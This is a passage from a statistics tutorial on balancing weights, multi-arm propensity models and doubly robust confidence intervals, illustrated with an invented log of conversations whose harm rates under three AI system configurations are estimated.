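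However, calibrated weights sometimes don't exist. In Tan's simulations with 20 covariates and 200 cases, or with 50 covariates and up to 400 cases, the fitting algorithm failed to converge in 30% to 99% of data sets. Maximum likelihood can return weights even when no calibrated weights exist. Failure to find calibrated weights can be a useful warning that the arm contains too few cases of some kind.

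### The smallest weights that balance

Analysts can also choose weights without writing down a propensity model. Wang and Zubizarreta (2019), in *Minimal Dispersion Approximately Balancing Weights*, put several published methods into one optimisation problem. With exact balance, and weights scaled to add up to n, it is to

minimise Σ χ(wᵢ) over the cases that received a,

subject to Σ wᵢ fⱼ(Xᵢ) over those cases = Σ fⱼ(Xᵢ) over all n cases, for every function fⱼ on the list.

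The function χ measures how extreme a weight is. Minimising it limits the noise and is also needed to choose one set of weights, because many sets usually satisfy the constraints.

In the invented log, balancing the count and the mean score leaves one of the three weights free. If the analyst chooses w₂, the weight at score 2, then w₁ = 14 − w₂ and w₀ = (12 + w₂)/7. The estimated number of harmful conversations is 68 + 17w₂ in 4,000. The weights are non-negative when w₂ is between 0 and 14, so weights that balance both quantities exactly can give estimates from 1.7% to 7.65%. If the harm rate were linear in the score, the estimate would be the same for every w₂.

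At the minimum, the method of Lagrange multipliers gives χ′(w) = θ · f(X), where θ contains one coefficient for each balanced function. Solving for w gives the weight, and its reciprocal is the implied propensity. For example, if χ(w) = w log w − w, then χ′(w) = log w, so the weight is exp(θ · f(X)). Each χ therefore implies a link function, as in regression, that relates the weight to θ · f(X).

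| χ(w) | Weight | Implied propensity | Weights for A | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w²/2 | θ · f | 1/(θ · f), inverse linear | 2.91, 5.64, 8.36 | 5.25% |
| w log w − w | exp(θ · f) | exp(−θ · f), log-linear | 2.98, 5.14, 8.86 | 5.5% |
| (w − 1) log(w − 1) − (w − 1) | 1 + exp(θ · f) | 1/(1 + exp(θ · f)), logistic | 3, 5, 9 | 5.5% |

The 3, 5 and 9 reappear in the last row, although the problem never mentions a propensity. Optimisation theory calls the search for weights the primal problem and the search for coefficients the dual problem, and both give the same weights. Writing g for the log-odds of receiving a, the dual problem for the logistic row is to minimise

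Σ { 1[T = a] · exp(−g(X)) + 1[T ≠ a] · g(X) },

while maximum likelihood minimises

Σ { log(1 + exp(g(X))) − 1[T = a] · g(X) }.

Balancing weights therefore come from a propensity model fitted with a different loss. The choice of χ determines the form of that model, which can be implausible. For example, the log-linear and inverse-linear forms allow weights below one, which would correspond to propensities above one.

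Ben-Michael and colleagues note that the weights from the squared measure in the first row reproduce the average prediction of a least-squares regression fitted in the arm. This is why these weights give an estimate of 5.25%, the same as the straight line's average prediction in the previous section. An analyst who averages the predictions of a linear regression is therefore already using balancing weights, some of which may be negative.

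### When the link function decides the answer

A wrong link can make balancing worse than maximum likelihood. This example uses the same 4,000 conversations and the same harm rates for A of 1%, 2% and 20%, but A's propensity is now exactly logistic in the score, with intercept 0 and slope −1.5. The true weights are then 2, 5.48 and 21.1, and A is expected to handle about 1,000, 219 and 38 conversations at the three scores. In a log with these proportions, maximum likelihood recovers the true propensities and gives an overall harm rate of 5.1% for A.

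Entropy balancing, which uses the χ in the second row of the table, gives 4.8% when the analyst balances A to the whole log. Its weights must grow by the same factor at each step, but the true weights grow by factors of 2.7 and then 3.8. The balanced weights are 1.93, 6.10 and 19.3, which is too low at the score where most of the harm occurs. More data from the same process would not correct this error.

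Calibration with the logistic link recovers 5.1% here, so the error comes from the exponential link, not from balancing itself. If the score's square were also balanced, the link would no longer matter, because the score takes three values and three constraints determine all three weights. Every χ in the table would then return the true weights. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude more generally that if the balanced functions are rich enough to describe all plausible confounding, the weights must approach the true inverse propensities and the link becomes secondary.

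### In what sense is entropy balancing doubly robust?

The political scientist Jens Hainmueller designed entropy balancing for a different target, the effect on the treated. The method leaves the treated group as it is and reweights the untreated cases to resemble it. For this target, Zhao and Percival (2017), in *Entropy Balancing Is Doubly Robust*, prove that the estimate converges to the truth if either of two conditions holds:

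- the log-odds of treatment are linear in the balanced functions;
- the expected outcome without treatment is linear in the balanced functions.

The method has no explicit outcome or propensity model. The outcome condition is enough on its own because balancing the functions also balances any linear combination of them. The treatment condition is enough on its own because the dual problem fits a logistic propensity model. Zhao and Percival also show that the estimate has the smallest possible large-sample variance if both conditions hold and the expected outcome under treatment is also linear in the functions.

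The link is now logistic because the target has changed. For A's conversations to represent the 3,000 that went to B and C, each of A's conversations needs a weight of (1 − e)/e, the odds of not being handled by A. Under a logistic model, these odds are exactly exponential in the covariates. In the invented log, the 3,000 conversations have a mean score of 0.8, and entropy balancing gives A's conversations weights of 2, 4 and 8. Adding one to each weight, so that A's conversations also represent themselves, gives 3, 5 and 9. Tan shows that this agreement with calibration holds in general.

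So when an analyst applies the exponential link to the whole population, only the part of the theorem's guarantee that relies on the outcome model still holds, as the estimate of 4.8% illustrates.

The two conditions for entropy balancing also depend on the same list of functions, so a single omission can break both. Leaving out the squared score does this for A, because neither its log-odds nor its harm rates are linear in the score, and the estimate stays at 5.5% however large the log becomes. Ordinary AIPW gives the analyst two partly separate chances of being right, because the outcome model can include terms that the propensity model lacks.

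### Balancing the arms against each other

The covariate balancing propensity score (CBPS), which Kosuke Imai and Marc Ratkovic proposed, also starts from a logistic model. For two arms, its basic version fits one set of propensities so that both arms have the same weighted covariate averages, which need not match those of the whole population. The weights in each arm add up to the same total, which need not be n.

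This is enough if the effect is the same for every case. Josey, Juarez-Colunga and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Covariate Balance using Bregman Distances*, prove that CBPS is doubly robust for the average effect under that assumption. If the effect varies, the two arms may resemble each other but still have the wrong mix of cases. In the invented log, C improves on A by 10 points at score 2 and not at all elsewhere, so the assumption is far from true.

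An improved version adds equations that match the arms to the population. Josey and colleagues prove that their form of it is doubly robust when the effect is linear in the balanced functions. Calibration avoids the problem by fitting each arm to the population separately.

### How much to balance, and how closely

The invented log has one covariate with three values, so an analyst can balance every function of it. Twenty yes-or-no covariates have more than a million combinations, so a log of 4,000 conversations would miss most of them. The analyst then has to decide which functions of the covariates matter most and accept some imbalance in the others.

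*Stable balancing weights* have the smallest variance among non-negative weights that keep each imbalance within a tolerance. The weights are linear in the balanced functions, with any negative values set to zero. Other choices of χ also allow tolerances. Wang and Zubizarreta show that a tolerance in the primal problem becomes a lasso penalty in the dual, which shrinks the coefficients and sets many to zero.

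Tan's reanalysis of the heart catheter data shows the effect of the penalty. Of 1,855 covariates and interactions, the calibrated model used 32. Each of the 32 had an imbalance of 0.102 standard deviations, equal to the tolerance, and none of the others had a larger imbalance. A lasso fitted by likelihood used 188 but left a larger maximum imbalance of 0.113.

For A, suppose the analyst lets the weighted mean score fall from 0.7 to 0.6 and keeps the logistic link. The largest weight drops from 9 to 7.2, and the standard error from noise from 0.95 to 0.79 percentage points. The estimate falls from 5.5% to 4.7%, so the bias is about as large as before but in the opposite direction.

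In Wang and Zubizarreta's four empirical studies, approximate balance reduced the root mean squared error by as much as half compared with exact balance, especially where overlap was limited. They propose an algorithm for choosing the tolerance for imbalance, but two years later Ben-Michael and colleagues still regarded how to choose it automatically as an open question.

*Kernel balancing* replaces the list of functions with a class, such as all functions below a certain roughness, and limits the worst imbalance within it. Although the class is infinite, the worst imbalance can be computed in finitely many steps using a kernel, which measures how similar two cases are. With a squared penalty on the weights, the link is the identity, so the weight is a smooth function of the covariates.

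The class of functions must not be too large. Ben-Michael and colleagues give an example of one that is, the class of all functions that change no faster than a fixed rate. With this class and a small enough penalty, the weights reduce to nearest-neighbour matching, whose bias remains important even in large samples when there are four or more covariates.

*Energy balancing* chooses weights that bring the arm's entire covariate distribution as close as possible to that of the whole log. It measures closeness by the energy distance, which is calculated from the average distances between pairs of cases and is zero only if the distributions match. It implies no particular link function. For A, the weights of 2.86, 6 and 8 bring the distance to zero, so energy balancing would give the correct 5.1%. With many covariates, an exact match is usually impossible, and how the analyst scales each covariate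 affects which mismatches remain.

### Why a linear outcome model adds nothing after exact balance

Balancing weights can also serve as the weights in AIPW. But if the outcome model is linear in the functions that the weights already balance exactly, the result is the same as plain weighting. Słoczyński, Uysal and Wooldridge (2025), in *Covariate Balancing and the Equivalence of Weighting and Doubly Robust Estimators*, prove this for the calibration equations above, which they call inverse probability tilting. With a linear outcome model m̂(a, X) = β · f(X),

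AIPW − IPW = β · [ (1/n) Σ f(X) − (1/n) Σ 1[T = a] · w(X) · f(X) ].

Exact balance makes the bracket zero, so the coefficients β don't affect the estimate. For A, the straight line predicts an average harm rate of 5.25%. Its errors, weighted by 3, 5 and 9, add 0.27 points and bring the estimate back to the 5.5% that weighting alone gave. Any other straight line would give the same estimate. With the unnormalised maximum-likelihood weights, the same outcome model does change the estimate, from 5.9% to 5.6%.

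The equivalence also holds for normalised weights and for a weighted regression whose predictions the analyst averages over everyone. Słoczyński and colleagues illustrate it with records of about 7,860 children whose mothers had applied for a cash-transfer programme in the early twentieth-century United States. In the simplest specification, using weights from a propensity model fitted by maximum likelihood, plain IPW gave an estimated effect on log age at death of 0.060, or about 6% longer life, while four other estimators gave between 0.010 and 0.011. With weights that balanced the covariates exactly, all five gave 0.0101.

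This removes an arbitrary choice, but it also means agreement between the five is no evidence that any of them is right. After exact balance, IPW and AIPW are the same analysis, so matching estimates from the two don't support each other.

An outcome model helps when it contains something that the weights do not balance. For A, an outcome model with a separate harm rate for each score would bring the AIPW estimate with weights of 3, 5 and 9 back to 5.1%. A logistic outcome model can also change the estimate, because its predictions are not linear in the covariates. Tan suggests using an outcome model differently, by adding its predictions to the functions that the weights must balance.

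When the weights balance covariates only approximately, even a linear outcome model is useful, because it can correct the imbalance that the tolerance allows. Ben-Michael and colleagues also give a large-sample reason to keep an outcome model. With weighting alone, their bound on the imbalance shrinks no faster than the standard error, so it doesn't guarantee that the bias becomes negligible relative to the standard error. With AIPW, the weights only have to balance the outcome model's error, which shrinks as the log grows if the model converges to the truth.

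## What changes in the weights when there are three or more configurations?

The calibrated weights of 3, 5 and 9 for A came from a model with two possibilities, A or not A. An analyst can fit such a model for each configuration, but this gives K separate models of a single choice, and their propensities may be inconsistent with one another. Many analysts instead compare the configurations two at a time, which causes a worse problem.

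### Pairwise comparisons can go in a circle

To compare A with B in this way, the analyst drops C's conversations, fits a two-arm propensity model to the other 3,000 and weights each arm to represent all 3,000. Lopez and Gutman found versions of this approach in economics, politics and public health. Each comparison can be correct for its own population, but the populations differ from pair to pair.

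Suppose the system had assigned the 4,000 conversations as before, but with these harm rates:

| Configuration | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Whole log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 4% | 14% | 4.5% |
| B | 4% | 4% | 5% | 4.2% |
| C | 1% | 4% | 11% | 3.9% |

Over the whole log, C is the safest and A the least safe. The pairwise comparisons give a different picture:

| Pair | Share of conversations at score 2 | Harm, first | Harm, second | Safer |
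|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 17% | 3.97% | 4.17% | A |
| B and C | 23% | 4.23% | 4.33% | B |
| A and C | 20% | 4.50% | 3.90% | C |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A does badly on high-risk requests, but its comparison with B contains relatively few of them. B does well on high-risk requests, and its comparison with C contains more of them. Collecting more data would not remove this cycle, because these figures contain no sampling error.

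A more common symptom is probably that the contrasts don't add up. With the original harm rates, the pairwise method puts A 1.0 point above B, B 0.93 points above C, and A 2.0 points above C. The order is right, but the first two gaps add up to 1.93 rather than 2.0.

Joining the pairs through a shared reference arm doesn't reliably fix this. One such method matches each case in the smallest arm to a similar case in each of the other two, and keeps the resulting triplets. Lopez and Gutman simulated this method with arms of 400, 800 and 800 cases and two covariates. After matching, the smallest arm had a median of about 0.7 on both covariates. Each of the other arms had a median of about 0.7 on one covariate and about 0 on the other, so no two arms had similar medians on both covariates.

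### One target for every arm

The solution is to choose the population first and weight every arm to it. Li and Li (2018), in *Propensity Score Weighting for Causal Inference with Multiple Treatments*, give a case that received configuration a a weight proportional to

h(X) / e(a, X),

where the function h describes how the target population differs from the log. Setting h(X) = 1 makes the whole log the target and gives ordinary IPW. Setting h(X) = e(C, X) makes C's conversations the target, and an indicator for one group of users restricts the comparison to that group.

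Any of these targets gives consistent contrasts, as long as h is the same for every arm. If the target is C's conversations, A's weights at the three scores are proportional to 0.43, 2 and 3, and B's to 0.30, 0.67 and 0.75. With the original harm rates, the weighted harm rates are then 7.1% for A, 5.3% for B and 4.1% for C. The 1.8-point gap between A and B and the 1.2-point gap between B and C add up to the 3.0-point gap between A and C.

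Li and Li also question the habit of using the whole sample as the target population, because a convenience sample may not represent any population of interest. A log from the first month after a launch may have this problem, since it covers early users and the company wants to know about later ones.

The weight formula for arm a contains only that arm's propensity, apart from any propensities in h. For example, two conversations might each have a 0.30 chance of going to A, while one has a 0.60 chance of going to B and the other has a 0.10 chance. Lopez and Gutman use these numbers to point out that the two conversations' outcomes may not be comparable one to one. But if A handles both, IPW correctly gives each a weight of 3.3 in A's average.

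### Counting equations and coefficients

The usual assignment model for K arms is multinomial logistic regression,

e(k, X) = exp(γₖ · f(X)) / Σₗ exp(γₗ · f(X)),

where f(X) is a list of p covariate functions. Adding the same vector to every γ changes nothing, so the analyst fixes one of them at zero. This leaves (K − 1)p coefficients. With three arms, a constant and the risk score, there are four.

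Balancing A to the whole log gives only p equations (two here). Under the multinomial model, A's weight is 1 + exp(g_B(X)) + exp(g_C(X)), where g_B and g_C are the log-odds of B and C relative to A. Because the model has four coefficients, A's weight at score 2 can take any value from 9 to just under 13 and still satisfy both equations. The estimated harm rate for A could therefore be anything from 5.5% to 7.2%.

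Balancing all the arms at once gives Kp equations, which is more than the number of coefficients (six equations for four coefficients). Lee, Ma and de Luna (2021), in *Covariate balancing for causal inference on categorical and continuous treatments*, handle this with the generalised method of moments, which minimises a weighted sum of squared imbalances. They rejected balancing only the contrasts, which lets two arms be wrong by the same amount, because the resulting estimate of the contrast is less efficient.

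If the assignment model is wrong, their estimator still converges to the truth provided that the balanced functions describe the outcomes correctly and some set of coefficients solves all the equations. A multinomial model with too few coefficients may have no such solution. Lee and colleagues suggest enriching the model, for example by giving each arm its own linear propensity model. This adds the missing coefficients, but the K propensities may then not sum to one.

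The outcome model has the reverse problem, with more equations than coefficients. To get valid intervals, Xu and Tan want small errors in the propensity coefficients to have no first-order effect on the AIPW estimate. Setting the derivatives of the AIPW formula with respect to those coefficients to zero gives (K − 1)p equations for the outcome model. For every other arm k, the outcome model's errors in arm a, multiplied by e(k, X)/e(a, X) and by each function in f, must average to zero. A linear outcome model for arm a has only p coefficients. For A, a straight line with two coefficients would have to satisfy four equations.

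With two arms, both counts equal p and the difficulty disappears, which is why methods designed for two arms don't extend automatically.

### Matching one arm to each of the others

Xu and Tan make the counts agree by splitting the mean for arm a according to who actually received what:

E[Y(a)] = E[1[T = a] · Y] + Σ P(T = k) · E[Y(a) | T = k],

where the sum runs over the other arms. The log already contains the first term. Each remaining term asks how the cases of one other arm would have turned out under a. The procedure for a linear outcome model is:

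1. For each other arm k, give a's cases the weight exp(gₖ(X)), where gₖ is linear in f(X). This is the modelled ratio of the propensity of k to that of a.
2. Choose the coefficients of gₖ so that a's weighted totals of the functions f equal the plain totals in arm k.
3. Fit a separate outcome regression for each k, using a's cases and the weights for that k.
4. Use each pair of fits in an AIPW estimate for the cases of arm k, and add the results to a's own logged outcomes.

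Step 2 now gives p equations for each of the K − 1 sets of propensity coefficients, and step 3 gives p equations for each of the K − 1 outcome regressions. Adding the corresponding equations together, and counting a's own cases once, gives the usual balance between a and the whole log.

The coefficients in step 2 minimise

Σ Σₖ { 1[T = a] · exp(gₖ(X)) − 1[T = k] · gₖ(X) },

where the outer sum runs over cases and the inner one over the other arms. This loss is convex, because an exponential is convex and the other term is linear. An algorithm that reaches a minimum has therefore found the best value, with no risk of stopping at an inferior one. Without a penalty, the loss separates into one problem for each k. Each is the entropy-balancing problem of the previous section, with arm k in the role of the treated group.

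Here are the weights for A:

| Risk score | To match B | To match C | Own case | Total | True inverse propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 0.52 | 1 | 3.01 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 2.57 | 1.37 | 1 | 4.94 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 4.43 | 3.63 | 1 | 9.06 | 8.00 |

With the first column of weights, A's 1,000 conversations count as 2,000 with a mean score of 0.7, like B's. With the second, they count as 1,000 with a mean score of 1, like C's. Of A's own conversations, 31 were harmful. Using the weights, we estimate that A would have produced another 109 harmful conversations among B's and 82 among C's, when the true numbers are 102 and 71. The total of 222 in 4,000 conversations gives a harm rate of 5.55%, compared with a true rate of 5.1%.

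The two outcome regressions fit different lines to the same data. The line for B's conversations predicts harm rates of −0.5%, 8.0% and 16.5% at the three scores, and the line for C's predicts −1.3%, 8.2% and 17.7%. They differ because A's true harm rates curve upwards, so the best line depends on which scores have the most weight. With exact balance, neither line changes the estimate of 5.55%, but the lines affect its standard error.

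With many covariates, Xu and Tan add a group lasso, a penalty that keeps or drops each covariate function for all K − 1 ratios together. Their theory also shows that more arms require more data. The number of functions that matter, multiplied by √(K − 1) · (K − 1 + log p), must be small compared with √n, where p is the number of candidate functions and n is the sample size. With 1,000 candidate functions, going from three arms to nine makes this multiplier about 3.3 times as large, which would take roughly eleven times the data to offset. The condition describes growth rates, so it gives only a rough idea of the sample size a particular log needs.

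### Propensities that don't sum to one

The matching loss depends on which arm's mean the analyst is estimating, so the whole procedure has to be repeated for B and for C. Maximum likelihood needs only one fit. The repeated fits also give conflicting accounts of the same conversation. The conflict is easiest to see with the simpler method of calibrating each arm against all the rest:

| Risk score | A | B | C | Sum |
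|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.159 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.278 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.500 | 0.440 | 1.05 |

At score 2, the three models' predicted shares of the conversations sum to 1.05. Xu and Tan's separate fits give sums of 0.98, 1.01 and 1.03.

Propensities that don't sum to one do little direct harm, because the estimate for each arm uses only that arm's weights. Rescaling them to sum to one would do more damage, since it would destroy the balance the fits were designed to achieve. For A, rescaling the propensities in the table raises the weighted mean score from 0.700 to 0.716 and the estimated harm rate from 5.5% to 5.7%. The sums matter when a formula uses several propensities at once, as Li and Li's generalised overlap weights do.

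Xu and Tan suggest that separate fits may help when the model is wrong, because each arm gets its own approximation. The worked example only partly supports this. B's true propensity is 0.5 everywhere, and calibrating B against the rest recovers it exactly. Matching B to A and C in turn gives weights of 2.02, 1.92 and 2.06 instead of the true weight of 2, because the log-odds of A and C relative to B are not linear in the score.

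One-against-the-rest classifiers, which machine-learning software often uses for several classes, have the same problem. When the analyst fits three logistic regressions by maximum likelihood, their propensities sum to 1.01, 0.97 and 1.02. If the multinomial model is right, the log-odds of A against everything else are −log(exp(g_B) + exp(g_C)), which is not linear in f(X) unless g_B and g_C differ only by a constant. The analyst should therefore not expect separate logistic regressions to converge to the true propensities.

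Lopez and Gutman describe an attempted fix for boosted trees, which build a classifier from many small decision trees. The analyst picks one arm as the reference, estimates the odds of every other arm relative to it, and converts those odds into propensities. The propensities sum to one, but they can change with the choice of reference arm.

In other data, the choice between a set of two-arm models and a multinomial model may hardly matter. An earlier study that Lopez and Gutman cite found correlations of about 0.99 between the two sets of probabilities. However, correlation is a weak test for weighting, because errors in the smallest propensities barely affect it.

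### Balancing the arms against one another

*Covariate Balancing Propensity Score* (Imai and Ratkovic, 2014) extends its method to several arms by numbering them and setting each arm's inverse-propensity-weighted covariate totals equal to those of the arm before it. With three arms, A must match B and B must match C. This gives (K − 1)p equations, exactly as many as the multinomial model has coefficients, and a single set of propensities that sum to one. The analyst can also combine these equations with those of maximum likelihood.

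As with two arms, matching the arms to one another can leave them all with the wrong mix of cases. In the worked example, all three arms end up with a weighted mean score of 0.714, while the log's mean is 0.700. Xu and Tan also object that these equations generally don't come from minimising any loss, let alone a convex one, which makes them hard to solve with many covariates.

Imai's talk *Covariate Balancing Propensity Score* (2014) replaced the successive differences with contrasts between groups of arms, such as the first two of four against the last two. Any exact solution to one set of equations also solves the other, because both require all the arms to match. The CRAN software page, *Covariate Balancing Propensity Score*, lists support for treatments with three or four values, which may be too few for a developer comparing many configurations.

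All the methods in this table use only a constant and the risk score:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 5.10% | 3.90% | 3.10% |
| Multinomial maximum likelihood, normalised weights | 5.88% | 3.97% | 3.00% |
| Calibration of each arm against the rest | 5.53% | 3.90% | 2.89% |
| Matching in turn (Xu and Tan) | 5.55% | 3.97% | 2.91% |
| Successive matching (Imai and Ratkovic) | 5.68% | 4.05% | 2.96% |

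Every method ranks the configurations correctly but overestimates the gap between A and C, putting it at 2.6 to 2.9 points when the true gap is 2.0. The balancing methods are more accurate for A and slightly less accurate for C. As before, adding the squared score to f(X) would make all four methods exact.

### Rare configurations

Each additional configuration leaves fewer conversations for the others. If ten configurations share a log equally, the average weight in each arm is ten, even when the system assigns them at random. Staged releases make the problem worse because a new configuration may handle only a few per cent of the traffic.

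A flexible classifier often predicts badly when one class is rare, and some of its estimated propensities are close to zero. *Calibrating Doubly-Robust Estimators with Unbalanced Treatment Assignment* (Ballinari, 2024) proposes training the classifier on a more balanced sample. With two arms, the analyst keeps every case in the rare arm and a random subset of similar size from the common one, then uses Bayes' rule to convert the fitted propensities back to the original proportions. The outcome models and the final average still use all the data.

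Ballinari tested this with random forests and cross-fitted AIPW on 1,000 simulated data sets per setting. With 4,000 cases, 100 of them treated, and a true effect of 1, the method reduced the root mean squared error from 0.188 to 0.129. Limiting the propensities to the range 0.01 to 0.99 reduced it only to 0.145, and discarding the surplus untreated cases from the whole analysis reduced it to 0.173. The method's 95% intervals contained the true effect 93.8% of the time, compared with 98.4% for standard AIPW.

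The benefit disappeared when the treated arm was large enough. When 800 of 8,000 cases were treated, the error was 0.044 with the method and 0.043 without it. In simulations based on records of unemployed people in Switzerland, with 5% of 2,000 people treated, the method reduced the error from 0.256 to 0.213.

All these tests had two arms, although Ballinari notes that the approach extends to more. For K arms, the analyst divides each fitted propensity by the fraction of that arm's cases kept in the training sample, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose three arms handle 80%, 15% and 5% of a log, and the analyst keeps one sixteenth of the first, a third of the second and all of the third. A conversation with fitted propensities of one third each then gets corrected propensities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, which match the arms' shares of the log. The approach makes the propensities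 more stable, but it can't add outcomes to an arm that has few.

### Checking balance across several arms

After weighting, analysts check whether the arms have similar covariates. For two arms, the usual measure is the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between their means divided by a standard deviation. By a common convention, an absolute value below 0.1 is negligible. With K arms, there are K(K − 1)/2 such differences for each covariate, and analysts usually report their mean or maximum.

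Cohen's f is an alternative from the analysis of variance. It measures how far each arm's average lies from the overall average:

f² = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · dₖ²,

where nₖ is the number of cases in arm k and dₖ is that arm's deviation in standard deviations. Before weighting, the mean risk scores in the worked example are 0.4 for A, 0.7 for B and 1.0 for C. With a standard deviation of 0.75 within arms, the mean pairwise difference is 0.53, the maximum is 0.80 and Cohen's f is 0.28.

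In *Cohen's f or Mean Standardized Differences?* (August 2026), Linden compared how well the three measures tracked actual bias. The simulation had three, four or six arms, between 200 and 10,000 cases, equal and unequal arm sizes, and four levels of confounding, including none. Linden analysed each of the 96,000 data sets without weights, with weights from a correct multinomial model, and with weights from a model that left out an interaction. The table shows the correlation of each measure with the average absolute bias of the arm means.

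| Weights | Cohen's f | Mean difference | Maximum difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.937 | 0.945 | 0.907 |
| Correct model | 0.791 | 0.788 | 0.776 |
| Misspecified model | 0.785 | 0.784 | 0.772 |
| All together | 0.933 | 0.936 | 0.919 |

Cohen's f and the mean difference perform almost equally well, and the maximum performs slightly worse. The figures of about 0.79 apply to an analyst who has already weighted the data. In a smaller set of simulations, Linden added a squared term and an interaction to the outcome. With correct weights, the correlation for f fell from 0.73 to 0.69, because all the measures use only covariate averages. The misspecification was mild and barely changed the bias, so the study doesn't show how well the measures would detect a badly wrong assignment model.

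The threshold of 0.1 should not be used for Cohen's f, which is on a smaller scale. In the simulations, f was about 0.63 times the mean difference with three arms and 0.77 times with six. Linden proves that with arms of equal size the ratio can't fall below √(3(K − 1)/(4(K + 1))), which is 0.61 for three arms. With unequal arms it can be lower. In data on 5,907 heart-failure patients, 5,141 of them in one arm, f was 0.065 before weighting, which would have passed a threshold of 0.1, although the mean difference was 0.134 and the maximum 0.201. Weighting reduced the three measures to 0.010, 0.038 and 0.057.

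Cohen's f can also hide a problem in a rare arm, because it weights each arm by its size. If the arms hold 80%, 15% and 5% of the log, and the smallest differs from both of the others by 0.4 standard deviations, the mean pairwise difference is 0.27 but f is only 0.09. A new safeguard on limited release could be in this position, so it is safer to follow Linden's advice and also report the figures for each arm and each pair.

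All three measures compare the arms with one another, not with the target population. In the worked example, the successive-matching weights would show zero imbalance on the risk score, although all three arms are slightly riskier than the target population. Comparing each arm's weighted averages with the averages for the whole log reveals this error.

The weights that match A to B and C in turn pass even that comparison, because they give a mean score of exactly 0.7. The analyst has to check the share of conversations at each score. At score 2, A's weighted share is 22.6% instead of 20%, a standardised difference of about 0.07. This is negligible by the usual convention, but most of the harm occurs at score 2, and A's estimated harm rate is 0.45 points too high.

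## Do confidence intervals stay valid when the assignment model is wrong?

An analyst would probably report A's overestimated harm rate with a 95% confidence interval, which should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated logs. A doubly robust estimate does not guarantee this coverage, because its bias can shrink more slowly than the interval's width as the log grows. The stronger property is a doubly robust interval, which reaches its stated coverage if either the assignment model or the outcome model is right.

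### How fitting errors reach the estimate

Suppose the assignment model for A is a logistic regression with coefficients γ, and the outcome model is linear with coefficients α, both using the functions f(X). As the log grows, the fitted coefficients settle at limits γ̄ and ᾱ. These are the true coefficients if the model is right, and otherwise whatever the fitting method converges to. Xu and Tan use a Taylor expansion around these limits:

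AIPW(α̂, γ̂) = AIPW(ᾱ, γ̄) + (α̂ − ᾱ) · D_α + (γ̂ − γ̄) · D_γ + smaller terms.

The first term on the right is an average over independent cases. It is centred on the truth if either model is right, and the simple standard error, computed from the AIPW contributions, describes its noise. The two products are additional error from fitting the models. For A against the rest, their slopes are

D_α = (1/n) Σ (1 − 1[T = A]/ē(X)) · f(X),

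D_γ = −(1/n) Σ 1[T = A] · ((1 − ē(X))/ē(X)) · (Y − m̄(X)) · f(X),

where ē and m̄ are the propensity and the prediction at the limits.

D_α is the imbalance in f(X) that remains after weighting, and it averages zero if the assignment model is right. D_γ is a weighted average of the outcome model's errors, and it averages zero if the outcome model is right. So estimation error in the outcome coefficients matters to first order only when the assignment model is wrong, and estimation error in the propensity coefficients matters to first order only when the outcome model is wrong.

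In the worked example, suppose the fitted line for A's harm rate is too steep by one percentage point per unit of risk score. With a constant propensity of 0.25, this error raises the AIPW estimate by 0.30 percentage points, because A's weighted conversations have a mean score of 0.4 instead of 0.7. With the maximum-likelihood propensities, it lowers the estimate by 0.04 points. With the calibrated weights of 3, 5 and 9, the estimate doesn't change, because these weights balance the mean score exactly.

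Calibration makes both slopes zero whether or not the models are right. The balance equations Tan studied set D_α to zero. To set D_γ to zero, the analyst fits the outcome model by weighted least squares, giving each of A's conversations the weight (1 − ê)/ê, which is 2, 4 or 8 here. This changes the line's predictions at the three scores from 0.2%, 7.4% and 14.6% to −0.7%, 8.1% and 16.9%.

The estimate is 5.5% whether the outcome line is fitted with or without weights, because no linear outcome model changes an exactly balanced estimate. But if the line is fitted without weights, an error of 0.1 in the slope of A's log-odds would move the estimate by about 0.11 points, and the simple standard error does not include this effect. Fitting the line with weights removes the effect to first order. With three or more arms, this requires the arm-by-arm fits described in the previous section.

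### Why penalties cause trouble

An analyst with a large log and a few covariates can get a valid interval without calibration by using ordinary regressions for the assignment and outcome models. Van der Laan, Luedtke and Carone (2024), in *Doubly robust inference via calibration*, note that with such parametric fits the estimate stays approximately normal around the truth if at least one model is right. The errors in the regression coefficients shrink like n^(−1/2) and are roughly normal, so they only add noise to the estimate. A sandwich variance that treats both regressions and the final average as one system of equations includes that noise, as does a bootstrap that refits both models in every resample.

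With hundreds of covariates, the analyst usually needs a penalty such as the lasso. The penalty biases the coefficients, and a bootstrap generally can't be trusted to correct this because the resamples are subject to the same penalty. The total error also shrinks more slowly. Xu and Tan's bound for the calibrated propensity coefficients is proportional to

s · √((K + log p)/n),

where s is the number of functions that matter and p is the number of candidates. With four arms, 300 candidates and 1,000 cases, the square root is about 0.10, while 1/√n is only 0.03. Multiplying by s widens the difference. If D_α or D_γ is not close to zero, errors of this size can distort the interval.

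With a penalty, calibration also no longer makes the slopes exactly zero, because each covariate may stay out of balance by up to the tolerance. The remaining error is at most about the tolerance times the total coefficient error, a product of order s(K + log p)/n. This becomes negligible next to the standard error if few enough functions matter, which is what the growth condition in the previous section requires.

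### Which model has to be right?

Xu and Tan cite proofs by Max Farrell in 2015 and by Victor Chernozhukov and co-authors in 2018 that, when both models are fitted by penalised maximum likelihood, the standard intervals are valid if both are right, or nearly so. Farrell's proof covers several arms, but Xu and Tan argue that in one step he wrongly treats the errors for the K arms as independent, even though each case belongs to exactly one arm. They handle this dependence in their own proof and say the same approach would work for penalised maximum likelihood.

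Tan proved in 2020 that calibration gives a doubly robust confidence interval for two arms if the outcome model is linear, and Xu and Tan extended the result to K arms. If the outcome model is nonlinear, their theorem requires the assignment model to be correct.

| How the analyst fits the models | Outcome model | What must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised maximum likelihood | Linear or nonlinear | Both models |
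| Penalised calibration | Linear | Either model |
| Penalised calibration | Nonlinear, such as logistic | The assignment model |

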